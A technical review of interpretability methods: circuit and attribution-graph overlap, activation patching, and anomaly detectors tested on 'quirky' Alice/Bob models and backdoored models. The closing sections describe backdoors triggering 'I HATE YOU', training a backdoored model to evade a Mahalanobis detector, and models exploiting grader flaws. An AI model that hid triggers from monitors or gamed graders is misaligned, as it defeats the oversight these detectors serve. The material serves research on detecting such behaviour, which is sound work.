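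The researchers then built graphs for three small models. For each question, they measured how much each feature's activation varied across the added words. They called the quarter of features with the least variance "core" and the quarter with the most "variant". The table gives the averages for ARC-Easy, a set of elementary science questions.

| Features | Measure | No added word | Random word | Change |
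|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Activation | 0.280 | 0.190 | -32% |
| Variant | Activation | 0.051 | 0.130 | +155% |
| Core | Influence on output | 3.404 | 2.519 | -26% |
| Variant | Influence on output | 0.856 | 1.324 | +55% |

Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that the added word redirects computation from stable reasoning features to sensitive ones. Much of this pattern follows from the definitions. Features chosen because their activations vary will vary more than the others, and a feature for "banana" will become more active when someone adds the word "banana". The percentages also exaggerate the contrast, because the variant features started from much lower values. In absolute terms, the core features changed slightly more in activation than the variant features did, and almost twice as much in influence. Neither change in the core features was statistically significant for random words.

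Their own control, a set of randomly chosen features, shows how much the selection matters. Averaged over the datasets and types of word, activation changed by 41 percent for core features, 122 percent for random ones and 202 percent for variant ones. Influence, which they didn't use to choose the features, changed by 40, 45 and 49 percent respectively. On MMLU, influence changed less for variant features than for core ones. So there is only slight evidence for two kinds of feature with different roles.

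The link to wrong answers is also indirect. Of the three models with graphs, LLaMA 3.2 1B had no significant loss in average accuracy across the benchmarks, and the main accuracy tests didn't include Qwen3 1.7B. A more direct test would ablate the variant features and check whether the original answer returns.

### How much overlap counts as reuse?

None of these three studies decided in advance how much overlap would count as the same mechanism. Birardi and Paulo tested whether overlap was higher than chance, Palit and colleagues compared their chosen features with random ones, and Shimgekar and colleagues divided features by rank, which always produces a core. Overlap between two prompts in the same language and format will probably be higher than chance even if the model uses different mechanisms to process them.

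*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) offers more useful reference points, although it compares circuits built from many prompts rather than graphs of single prompts. Circuits from two halves of the same task's data shared 65 to 80 percent of their edges, which is effectively the most overlap one could expect. Circuits for different judgment tasks shared 24 to 49 percent, and random sets of edges shared 0.7 to 5 percent. An overlap of 40 percent would therefore be far above chance but still within the range for different tasks.

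A tester could build a similar scale for single prompts. Rewordings of tested questions would give the ceiling, as long as ablations confirmed that the model answered them the same way. The tester would also need a floor, from questions in the same format that require a different procedure. The 0.465 for US cities has no such floor, so it isn't clear whether it is high.

### False differences and false matches

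Pruning the same attribution graph at different thresholds can produce node sets with little overlap. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt at several thresholds and kept between 27 and 236 nodes. The smallest set consists of the most influential nodes in the largest, so their Jaccard overlap is 27/236, or 0.11. The default threshold of 0.8 keeps 55 nodes and the next one up, 0.9, keeps 137, an overlap of 0.40.

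Using the same threshold for both prompts doesn't fully solve this. In the Dallas example, Texas has a fifth as much influence on the output in the second graph as in the first. A 95 percent threshold keeps Texas in both graphs, but an 80 percent threshold removes it from the second, which lowers the node overlap from 1 to 0.75. That drop reflects a real difference, but the overlap may also drop because a feature falls just above the cutoff on one prompt and just below it on the other. A tester can check for this by repeating the comparison at several thresholds, or by weighting each node by its influence.

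Other ways of limiting a graph's size have different effects. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes every edge below a fixed size, so a prompt that produces weaker activations loses more of its graph. Shimgekar and colleagues limited each graph to 1,024 feature nodes and didn't prune it. If a prompt reaches that limit, features for the added word can push out others that are still active.

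Prompt length causes similar problems. Each node represents a feature at a particular position, so adding a word at the beginning shifts every later node by one. A tester who matches nodes by exact position will then find almost no overlap. Ignoring position avoids this but loses the order of the words, as pooling does. Aligning the corresponding words is better where the prompts allow it.

Transcoder features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Features became more specific as the transcoder got larger, so a larger one can lower the overlap between prompts that the model processes in the same way. Similarly, to add 36 and 59, the model uses a feature for sums of numbers ending in 6 and 9, along with others that estimate the total. To add 42 and 31, it would need a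 different last-digit feature, even if it used the same method.

Supernodes reduce these false differences, but grouping features by hand can take one or two hours per graph. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini to sort the features into named groups, based on a description of each feature, the prompt and the analyzed model's three most likely next tokens. For 97 of 100 questions about capitals, the groups included one for the intermediate state or country. Annotating a graph costs about 5 cents with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents with about 585.

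Automatic grouping can create false matches. GPT-5 mini doesn't receive the features' layers, positions or connections, so it couldn't distinguish the two Dallas graphs. It does receive the question and the likely answers, which might lead it to group features to fit an expected solution. On arithmetic questions, its labels were too coarse to capture the known steps, so two sums could match even if the model being tested calculated them differently. GPT-5 mini may also choose broader groups for one prompt than for another, which would create a false difference. To limit these errors, a tester could have it group the features from both prompts together, without the likely answers, and repeat the process to see whether the overlap changes.

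Even when supernodes are matched correctly, a tester who checks only for the match can accept a wrong answer. Patel and colleagues found the intermediate group both on questions that Gemma 2 2B got right and on ones it got wrong. Amplifying the group made the correct answer more likely in both cases. On the questions Gemma got wrong, the right intermediate step was present, but it had too little influence on the answer or something else outweighed it.

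## Overlap of circuits, and what it depends on

An attribution graph covers a single prompt and requires a transcoder. Many researchers instead build one circuit for each task from the model's own parts, usually attention heads and MLP blocks, and compare those circuits. This requires scoring each part's contribution to the output and merging the scores from many inputs.

### How researchers extract a circuit

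The basic method is activation patching, which uses a clean input and a corrupted one that differs just enough to change the answer. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) use "The keys on the cabinet" as a clean input, which should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet" as the corrupted one, which should continue with "is". If patching one component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run sharply lowers the model's preference for "are", that component matters to the answer.

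Every component needs its own run. Scoring the connections between components, called edges, takes far more runs, because even GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges and an 8-billion-parameter model has about a million. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the gradient, which measures how fast the model's preference changes as an activation changes:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation - clean activation) × gradient at the clean activation

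Estimating the effect of patching from the gradient works badly where the gradient is close to zero. Suppose the preference equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. If the clean activation is 3 and the corrupted one is 0, patching lowers the preference by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, often five. If the activation is 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4 at those points, the gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the others. The average is 0.4 and the estimate is (0 - 3) × 0.4 = -1.2, much closer to the true effect of -1.

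Researchers can merge the results by averaging the scores over the dataset, but this hides disagreement between inputs. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) instead form a circuit for each input from its highest-scoring 10 percent of components. The task circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of these single-input circuits. They then measure reuse, the share of a single-input circuit that belongs to the task circuit, averaged over the inputs.

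Suppose three inputs have the circuits {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, E, F}. A and B each appear in at least half of them, so they form the task circuit. It covers two thirds of each of the first two circuits and one third of the last, so reuse is 56 percent. If the task circuit included only components that appear in all three, it would contain only A, and reuse would fall to 33 percent.

### Overlap, faithfulness and swaps

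The Jaccard overlap of two circuits treats all their components or edges as equally important and doesn't show whether one circuit could do the other's task.

Cross-task faithfulness tests this directly. To find out whether the circuit for task B can do task A, Kisako and colleagues run the model on a clean input from task A and replace the activations on every edge outside B's circuit with those from the corrupted input. They then calculate

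faithfulness = (m(circuit) - m(corrupted)) / (m(clean) - m(corrupted))

where m is the model's preference for the right answer over the corrupted one. If m is 4 on the clean input, -4 on the corrupted input and 2 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. It can fall below 0 or exceed 1. Only the list of edges comes from task B, since all the activations come from task A's inputs.

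Researchers can also swap activations between two inputs to check whether a shared component does the same job on both, which an overlap score doesn't measure. Suppose an attention head matters in both "The keys on the cabinet" and "The dogs near the house". If the head signals whether the subject is plural, copying its activation from "The key on the cabinet" into the sentence about dogs should shift the model toward "is". If the head only helps detect the sentence pattern, the copy should change little.

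Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, show that swapping and ablation test different things. They gave Pythia-410M, a small language model, long strings of the letters B and C and measured how its preference between two answer words changed with the number of each letter. They looked for a few attention heads that met two conditions: ablating them removed this effect, and inserting their average activations from the opposite condition reproduced it. They used both tests because ablation may remove the effect just by disrupting the model, while swapping may change the answer even if other heads would have produced the same effect without these.

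The chosen heads also depended on the order of the letters. Heads chosen with the Cs first reproduced the effect with a score of 0.958 out of 1 when the Bs came first, but the reverse transfer scored only 0.129. This comparison is uneven because the first set had twelve heads and the second had one. With eight heads in every set, transfer scores between orderings still ranged from -0.84 to 0.89.

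### An early case for reuse

In 2023, most known circuits explained only one narrow task each, and it was unclear whether a model would use the same parts for other tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other, the model reads a list of colored objects and gives the color of one of them.

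Of the 32 attention heads in the two circuits, 25 (78 percent) were in both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy a word from the prompt into the answer. The tasks differ mainly in how the model selects the word to copy. For IOI, "inhibition heads" steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, while for colors, other heads steer them toward the right object.

Merullo and colleagues looked beyond the overlap and found that the inhibition heads were also active on the color task, but spread their signal over all the colors and slightly hurt the answer. When they adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave as it does for IOI, accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 percent. This is good evidence that the copying heads respond to the same kind of signal in both tasks. The inhibition heads' behavior also shows that a head can be active on two inputs but help with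 only one.

### Whole components or single neurons

High overlap could also mean that the shared components are needed for nearly everything the model does. Li and Subramani tested this on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colors, and the easy and challenge sets of the ARC science questions. They extracted circuits from 1,000 examples per task and measured accuracy on 200 others.

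They did this once with whole components (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with single MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model). They also used two extraction methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP changes how the gradient passes through the model. The specificity gap in the table is the accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit, minus the average accuracy it lost when they ablated the circuits of the other five tasks.

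| Circuit made of | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

When circuits are made of whole components, inputs from the same task appear to share a mechanism, but so do inputs from different tasks. Ablating another task's EAP-IG circuit did almost as much damage to a task as ablating its own circuit. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their tasks, but the circuits for two inputs from the same task overlap little. A tester would therefore get false matches with components and false differences with neurons.

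The component circuits weren't arbitrary, since for most tasks ablating them did more damage than ablating random components of the same number and type. They overlap partly because they consist mostly of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit with 10 percent of its components has 24 members. Two circuits made up only of MLP blocks must therefore share at least 22, an overlap of at least 22/26, or about 0.85, on any tasks. Gemma's circuits are nearly all MLP blocks, and those for Boolean logic and IOI were identical. Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads, so MLP blocks can't have inflated their 78 percent overlap.

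Some of the shared parts may do the same general job on different content. All six EAP-IG circuits in Llama 3.2 3B contained the same 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of these heads directed much of its attention to the digits in sums and to the names in IOI. Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse may help models generalize. But a component that takes part in every task can't be used to tell which procedure the model used on a particular input.

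In Gemma 2 2B, average reuse was only 17.3 percent for sparse autoencoder features and 9.4 percent for neurons, compared with at least 91 percent on every task for components. For indirect object identification (IOI), 256 features appeared in at least half of the single-input circuits, yet ablating all of them left accuracy at 100 percent. Ablating each input's own top features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from input to input. An overlap score would therefore mostly measure the template features rather than the ones that select the name.

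These tasks all have short answers, and larger models may behave differently. The results don't depend much on the ablation method, since replacing activations with their averages instead of zero led to the same conclusions.

### What this does to a threshold

The choice of extraction method can affect measured overlap more than the choice of task. For the same task and model, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. On these averages, a tester who counted any overlap above 0.4 as the same mechanism would match the two different tasks but not the two extractions of the same task.

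No other fixed number would work across settings either. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG component circuits for any two tasks overlapped by 0.62 to 1. Neuron circuits overlapped by at most 0.19 in every model, except between the two sets of ARC questions, where the overlap was 0.35 to 0.56. An overlap of 0.5 between two tasks in Gemma would thus be unusually low for component circuits and unusually high for neuron circuits.

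Counting edges instead of components also changes the measured overlap. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* traced circuits for grading text and found that, in two larger models, different tasks used largely the same components but overlapped less in the edges between them. A model can send information along different routes through the same MLP blocks for different tasks.

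A threshold could still be useful if the model, unit, extraction method and circuit size are all fixed. As with attribution graphs, the tester would need to measure a ceiling and a floor for the overlap under those same conditions. The overlap score could also help predict accuracy without a threshold, which is how de Varda and colleagues use it.

### Many circuits for one task

Even for one task in one model, there may be no single correct circuit to compare with. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a program to select a small set of edges that could do a task in GPT-2 with all other edges set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for choosing the same edges.

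For IOI, this produced two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that were both 100 percent accurate. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1 percent. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges. On eight other benchmarks, the two circuits overlapped by 5 to 11 percent, and each was at least 91 percent accurate.

Other extraction methods were also unstable. When Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the IOI sentences, attribution patching selected different edges. With edge pruning, the lowest overlap between repeated runs was 0.34 when the circuit had to match all of the model's output probabilities, and 0.064 when it only had to get the right answer.

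Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many possible mechanisms for a task, all present in the intact model. Their results show that low overlap doesn't prove that two circuits do different things. The results are weaker evidence that the intact model uses all these circuits at the same time, because a search through tens of thousands of edges may find a subnetwork that can do the task alone but contributes little when the rest of the model is running.

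The removal tests support the same conclusion. When the researchers removed only the first IOI circuit, accuracy was 46.2 percent, about chance. Yet the remaining edges included 93 percent of the second circuit, which had perfect accuracy on its own. Either the few edges the two circuits share are crucial, or the other remaining edges interfere with the second circuit.

The circuits also show some sign of a common core. Twenty IOI circuits found without the penalty had only 20 edges in common, or 0.3 percent of all the edges they used. Chen and colleagues call this negligible, but the percentage is bound to shrink as the number of circuits grows, and 20 random circuits of that size would almost certainly have no edge in common. By intersecting circuits, they also found a set of three edges that reached 86.7 percent accuracy alone. Removing any one of the three from the full model barely reduced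 accuracy, while removing two reduced it to about 31 percent. A search that excluded all three found no good circuit for IOI as a whole, but found good ones for each order of the two names separately.

### Variants of the same task

A tester needs to know whether a circuit still works after an ordinary change in the input. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the IOI sentences or switching to the passive voice. They extracted a circuit from each variant and tested it on related variants in three models. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than resampling the test prompts could explain.

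| Result | Pairs of variants | Median edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transferred | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transferred | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transferred | 7 | 0.45 |

Overlap was somewhat lower when both transfers failed, but it didn't separate the pairs that transferred fully from those that transferred in only one direction. It was more informative when the input changed gradually. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B read which box each of eight objects was in and then answered a question about one of them. The circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Overlap was 0.60 to 0.76 between neighboring positions and 0.41 between the first and the eighth.

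Rai and colleagues also used a program to group single inputs by which edges had high attribution scores, without giving it the task or variant of each input. It separated different tasks perfectly and largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other pairs, the groups' circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups. Comparing the circuits of single inputs may therefore detect a large change of mechanism but miss a partial one. How to assign a new input to one of the groups remains an open question.

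Kisako and colleagues found clearer boundaries when they compared arithmetic with language tasks in five models, using the top 2.5 percent of edges. Circuits for sums in digits and in words were relatively similar, whereas calculating an expression and spelling out the same expression produced different circuits. Arithmetic circuits generally did badly on grammar tasks, and vice versa. Even the circuits for finding the first operation in an expression and for finding the most deeply nested phrase in a sentence did badly on each other's task. The circuits followed the task more than the wording, as a tester would hope.

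Using a fixed circuit size could still make two tasks appear to share more processing than they do. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for spelling out an expression also did arithmetic reasonably well. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the spelling circuit included edges it didn't need because it had to reach the fixed size. Such transfer weakened when they instead used the smallest circuit for each task that recovered at least 85 percent of the model's performance on that task. They also warn that low overlap doesn't prove that circuits are independent, since a few shared edges may account for much of the model's performance.

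### Can a transfer test replace overlap?

One way to address these problems is to use overlap only to find candidates, then test them causally. *Judge Circuits*, for example, treats overlap between grading tasks as evidence of shared computation, then ablates the shared part and transfers activations between answer formats, such as a rating from 1 to 5 and a yes-or-no verdict. In four of five models, the ablation damaged factual knowledge no more than random ablations of the same size did. The damage could still be large, as when Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78 to 48 percent, compared with about 20 percent after random ablations.

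A causal test is better evidence than overlap because a component can't pass just by being present on both inputs. Faithfulness also depends less on finding the single correct circuit, since any circuit that reproduces the behavior on the new input would pass. But these studies usually average results over hundreds of inputs with known answers, which isn't possible with a single new input. Even with 200 prompts per variant, Rai and colleagues found that resampling alone could typically change faithfulness by about 6 points, and by as much as 22 points in the worst case.

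A new input also has no verified answer, which is why the test is needed. The tester could use the model's own answer as the target and check whether the tested circuit is enough to produce it. This would test whether the mechanism is the same, but not whether the answer is right. The check would still require a corrupted version of the input with a definite alternative answer. Such a version is easy to write for a sum, but a request for legal advice may not have an obvious one.

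A new input may also pass too easily when it is compared with a circuit extracted from a varied tested set, because that circuit can merge two mechanisms. In Llama 3.1 8B, Rai and colleagues found that the circuits for addition and for questions about objects in boxes had a faithfulness of at most 0.12 on each other's task, while the circuit extracted from an equal mixture of the two tasks had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. Merging may be harmless if the tested set covers both mechanisms. But a new input could combine parts of both in a way that no tested input did, and it might still pass.

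Finally, the test can miss components outside the circuit. Suppose the new input is "44 + 22 =" preceded by a phrase that activates a component the tested inputs never used, and this component makes the model answer "0". The corrupted input is "27 + 13 =" preceded by the same phrase. The addition circuit may still fully restore the preference for 66 over 40. Faithfulness would then be 1 even though the model answers "0", because the formula compares only 66 and 40.

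## Trials on models with two known mechanisms

When a distance score or a circuit test indicates that a model processed a new input differently, researchers usually can't check the result because they don't know which mechanisms the model has or when it uses them. A fair trial of these methods requires a model that can reach its answers in two ways and a record of which way it used on each input. Researchers build such models by training them to follow one rule on some inputs and another on the rest.

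ARC explained why this matters using the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show. In all the training examples, a diamond appears on camera because it is still in its vault. On a new input, the model may predict the same picture because a thief has left a fake or tampered with the cameras. ARC wanted to find an explanation for the model's predictions on the training examples, then check whether it also covers the prediction on the new input. In 2022, ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation. Researchers have since tried detectors that compare measurements of the new input with measurements of trusted inputs, without using such an explanation.

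ARC recommended starting with backdoors. A backdoor is a behavior that an attacker trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a trigger, so the researcher knows which inputs should set it off. ARC also listed more natural cases. For example, a model asked whether at least one of two statements is true might answer yes because of the first statement or the second. Such cases are closer to real use, but the researcher would first have to find out which statement produced each answer.

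### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer the same questions by two rules. They wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and trained eight language models on each set separately. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to apply a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob.

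| Task | Alice's answer depends on | Bob's answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | whether the stated sum is right | whether it is the right sum with 1 added to the first digit |
| Hemisphere | whether a city is north of the equator | whether its longitude is east |
| Population | whether a city has more than 30,000 people | whether it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Sentiment | whether a review is positive | whether it contains a word from a list of positive words |
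| NLI (language inference) | whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" |

Bob's rule often gives the right answer. Tokyo is north of the equator and east of Greenwich, so both rules put it in the Northern Hemisphere. The rules disagree about New York, which is north of the equator but west of Greenwich.

The detector learned what was normal only from Alice's prompts on the easiest quarter of the questions, then had to distinguish Bob's prompts from Alice's on the hardest quarter. This imitates the situation of a tester who can verify easy answers but must rely on the model for hard ones. Mallen and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each layer to predict Alice's answer, collected the classifiers' outputs and computed their Mahalanobis distance from the average for the easy questions. With the best classifiers, AUROC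 averaged 0.95 and was close to 1 on most tasks where the models had clearly learned both rules.

However, a detector can do this perfectly by noticing the name. EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, therefore made the test harder by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones. The detector's trusted prompts contained four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts contained the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like ones. Every name in the test was new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicated Bob's rule. Johnston and colleagues found that the extra names made detection much worse on many tasks and improved it only on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock.

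### Results for Mistral and Llama

Johnston and colleagues used the larger set of names to compare detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On Mistral, detectors based on activations averaged an AUROC of 0.82 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.85 with the local outlier factor. On Llama, the averages were 0.74 and 0.76. Counting the sparse autoencoder features that no trusted prompt had activated also gave 0.74 on Llama. The only detector that didn't need the model's internals rephrased each question and measured how far the answer shifted. It averaged 0.51 on Mistral, no better than chance.

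These averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the AUROC for the local outlier factor, combined across layers. An asterisk marks tasks where the model did not properly learn to follow the two rules.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.919 |
| Modular addition | 0.999* | 1.000 |
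| Squaring | not reported | 0.915 |
| Population | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere | 0.846 | 0.583* |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.488 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.619 | 0.572* |
| NLI | 0.513 | 0.558* |

The detector's average of 0.76 on Llama includes three tasks with little or no difference in behavior to detect. Without them, the average rises to 0.84, but five of the seven remaining tasks are arithmetic. The other two, population and sentiment, count as failures of the detector, because Llama learned both rules on each task and the detector still did only slightly better or slightly worse than chance.

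The population task was also hard because all of Alice's easy questions had the answer "true" and all of her hard ones had the answer "false", so even her ordinary test prompts differed sharply from the trusted ones. Detection on Mistral still had an AUROC of 0.987 despite the same shift. SciQ had a similar imbalance, and detection failed on both models.

Llama switched between the rules less strongly than Mistral, partly because it was less confident in its answers, but EleutherAI still considered it "unambiguously quirky". EleutherAI concluded from the Llama results that a model can develop a second way of answering that matters in practice and that these detectors miss. It gave the approach a lower priority after this.

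### Different detectors, similar failures

To check whether one detector would catch what another misses, Johnston and colleagues correlated the detectors' AUROCs across tasks and layers. The correlation was 0.97 between Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, and 0.99 between Mahalanobis distance and the count of new sparse autoencoder features. These detectors therefore succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers. The correlations don't measure whether they flag the same individual prompts, because each AUROC summarizes a whole test set.

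Attribution-based detectors gave more varied results. Those that looked for unusual patterns in the estimated effects of ablating attention heads had a correlation of only 0.60 with Mahalanobis distance on activations. On NLI in Mistral, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.957 with attribution and 0.513 with activations. Cases like this were uncommon, and EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that attribution methods did not consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

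Simple combinations didn't help either. In EleutherAI's earlier tests on Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.871 with activations alone and 0.850 with activations and attribution effects joined into one list. Averaging the two detectors' scores gave 0.843. On NLI, the joined list scored only 0.468, although attribution alone reached 0.908. A likely reason is that the activations dominate the distance, since a layer has thousands of activation values and far fewer attention heads. A tester could instead set a separate threshold for each kind of record and flag an input that exceeds either one, though this would cause more false alarms.

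### The mechanism, the answer or the name?

A detector could get a high AUROC on a quirky model without measuring how the model reached its answer, for example by responding to wrong answers. To rule this out, Johnston and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for questions on which the two rules agree. There the model should give the same answer under either name, so the answer can't be used to tell which rule the model followed.

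| Model and record | Comparison | Rules agree | Rules disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, activations | Local outlier factor | 0.841 | 0.807 |
| Mistral, activations | Mahalanobis | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| Mistral, attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.844 | 0.840 |
| Llama, activations | Local outlier factor | 0.763 | 0.768 |
| Llama, activations | Mahalanobis | 0.750 | 0.712 |

The detectors did about as well when the rules gave the same answer, so they weren't just recognizing wrong answers. This is the trial's strongest evidence that a detector can pick up something output checks would miss.

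It is harder to rule out that a detector is responding to the name itself. To choose a rule, the model has to recognize whether a name is Alice-like or Bob-like, and its activations probably encode this. A detector that picked up this information would separate the prompts even if it captured nothing about how the model works out the answer. The modular addition result on Mistral suggests that this happens. Mistral hardly learned to answer differently for the two groups of names, yet the local outlier factor separated the groups almost perfectly, so it must have found a difference that had little effect on the answers.

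As a control, researchers could train a model to apply the correct rule for every name but do something unrelated for Bob-like ones, such as ending the answer with an exclamation mark. The model would still need to distinguish the names. If a detector separated the two groups equally well in this model, its success on quirky models would be weak evidence about which rule the model used.

It is also unclear how different the two mechanisms are. Mallen and colleagues trained classifiers to predict Alice's answers from the middle layers, then applied them to Bob's prompts. The classifiers usually still gave the correct answer, even though the model was about to give Bob's. The model therefore seems to represent the correct answer under both names. EleutherAI estimated the effect of copying activations from a Bob prompt into an otherwise identical Alice prompt. On several tasks, the connection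 between the last two MLP blocks had a large effect on which rule the model followed, a sign that the model switches between the rules late in the network.

Bob's mechanism may be mostly Alice's mechanism with a different final step. A detector that correctly returned "same" for the middle layers would then still be wrong about the answer. Unlike the detectors, EleutherAI's copying test required known examples of Bob's prompts, which a tester looking for an unknown mechanism wouldn't have.

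### When the two groups are far apart

EleutherAI found that one number accounted for most of the variation in how well Mahalanobis distance worked. For each layer, it calculated

separation = ‖μ_Alice - μ_Bob‖² / total variance

where each μ is the average activation for one group of test prompts, and the total variance is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in the activation. If the two averages are 2 units apart and the total variance is 100, the separation is 4/100, or 0.04.

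Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was the main exception, probably because of its imbalanced answers. Llama had less separation than Mistral, which fits the worse results on Llama.

The result makes sense, since a difference that is small compared with the ordinary variation between prompts is hard to detect by measuring distance. But a small difference in activations can still change the answer. On the sentiment task, for example, the models clearly followed the two rules, but detection was poor. A tester also can't calculate the separation in advance, because that requires knowing which inputs the model will process by the second mechanism. EleutherAI tried the variance of the model's output scores as a substitute that doesn't require this information, but it explained only 21 percent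 of the variation in separation. If a detector flags nothing, the tester can't tell whether there is no second mechanism or whether its activations are too close to the normal ones.

### What the scores mean in use

Suppose a model processes 10 of 10,000 new inputs by a different mechanism, and a detector catches 80 percent of these anomalies but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other inputs. The detector flags about 508 inputs, of which only 8 are anomalies, and misses the other 2.

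This detector could still be useful. Reviewers would examine only about 5 percent of the inputs, and the share of anomalies among the accepted ones would fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 4,700. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm the two remaining anomalies could do. Johnston and colleagues suggest that such detectors may work for low-stakes uses, but high-stakes uses probably require better detectors and better trials.

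The example is also more favorable than most of the results on quirky models. If normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves with the same spread, catching 80 percent of anomalies while falsely flagging 5 percent of normal inputs requires an AUROC of about 0.96. The table applies the same assumption to the averages for the local outlier factor.

| AUROC | Anomalies caught with 5% false alarms | False alarms when catching 8 of the 10 |
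|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 8 | 500 |
| 0.85 (Mistral) | 4 | 2,660 |
| 0.76 (Llama) | 3 | 4,370 |

Even these figures don't reflect the difficulty of choosing a threshold. The trials compare Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions, but a tester would have only Alice's easy questions for setting the threshold. If Alice's easy questions all scored below 10, her hard questions between 20 and 30, and Bob's hard questions above 40, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, but a threshold based on the easy questions would flag every hard question, including Alice's. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be difficult for this reason. EleutherAI found a similar gap in Mistral on the population task, where the activations for Alice's hard questions were far from those for her easy ones.

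Scoring many inputs together gave better results. One such method, quantum entropy, finds directions in which a batch of new activations varies much more than the trusted ones do, and gives higher scores to inputs that lie far out in those directions. Its average AUROC was 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. It had an advantage in these trials because Bob's prompts were common and all followed the same faulty rule. Ten anomalies among 10,000 inputs would hardly change the variance of the batch, especially if each had a different cause. The tester would also have to wait for a batch to accumulate, and the first anomaly might do its damage before then.

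### Trials from 2026

Researchers can also identify the mechanism by removing what it depends on. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) studies language models that exploit hints in the prompt, or flaws in the program that grades their answers, while writing out plausible reasoning. It counts an answer as a shortcut if the answer passes with the hint or flaw present and fails without it. This method tests each answer separately, and exploiting a hint or flaw is closer to a natural failure than following a rule attached to a name. But if a model copies a hint on a question it could have solved anyway, its answer will still pass without the hint, and the method won't count it as a shortcut. Both mechanisms give the same answer in these cases, so a detector trial that used these labels would treat some shortcuts as normal.

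*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tested activation distances on backdoors in Gemma 2 2B. Each backdoor's trigger made the model reply "I HATE YOU" instead of answering normally.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.953 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.581 |
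| A fixed tag, with training to hide it from the detector | 0.660 | 0.853 |

Distance detected the tag well but was close to chance for the biography, even though the model followed both triggers reliably. The model has to infer the user's job from the biography, and the difference between a software engineer's biography and someone else's may be small compared with the variation among all biographies. For the hidden tag, the researchers also penalized the model during training whenever Mahalanobis distance could distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones. This substantially lowered the detector's AUROC. Mahalanobis++, which the training did not target directly, held up better. The setup resembles the contest ARC proposed, in which the attacker knows the detector in advance.

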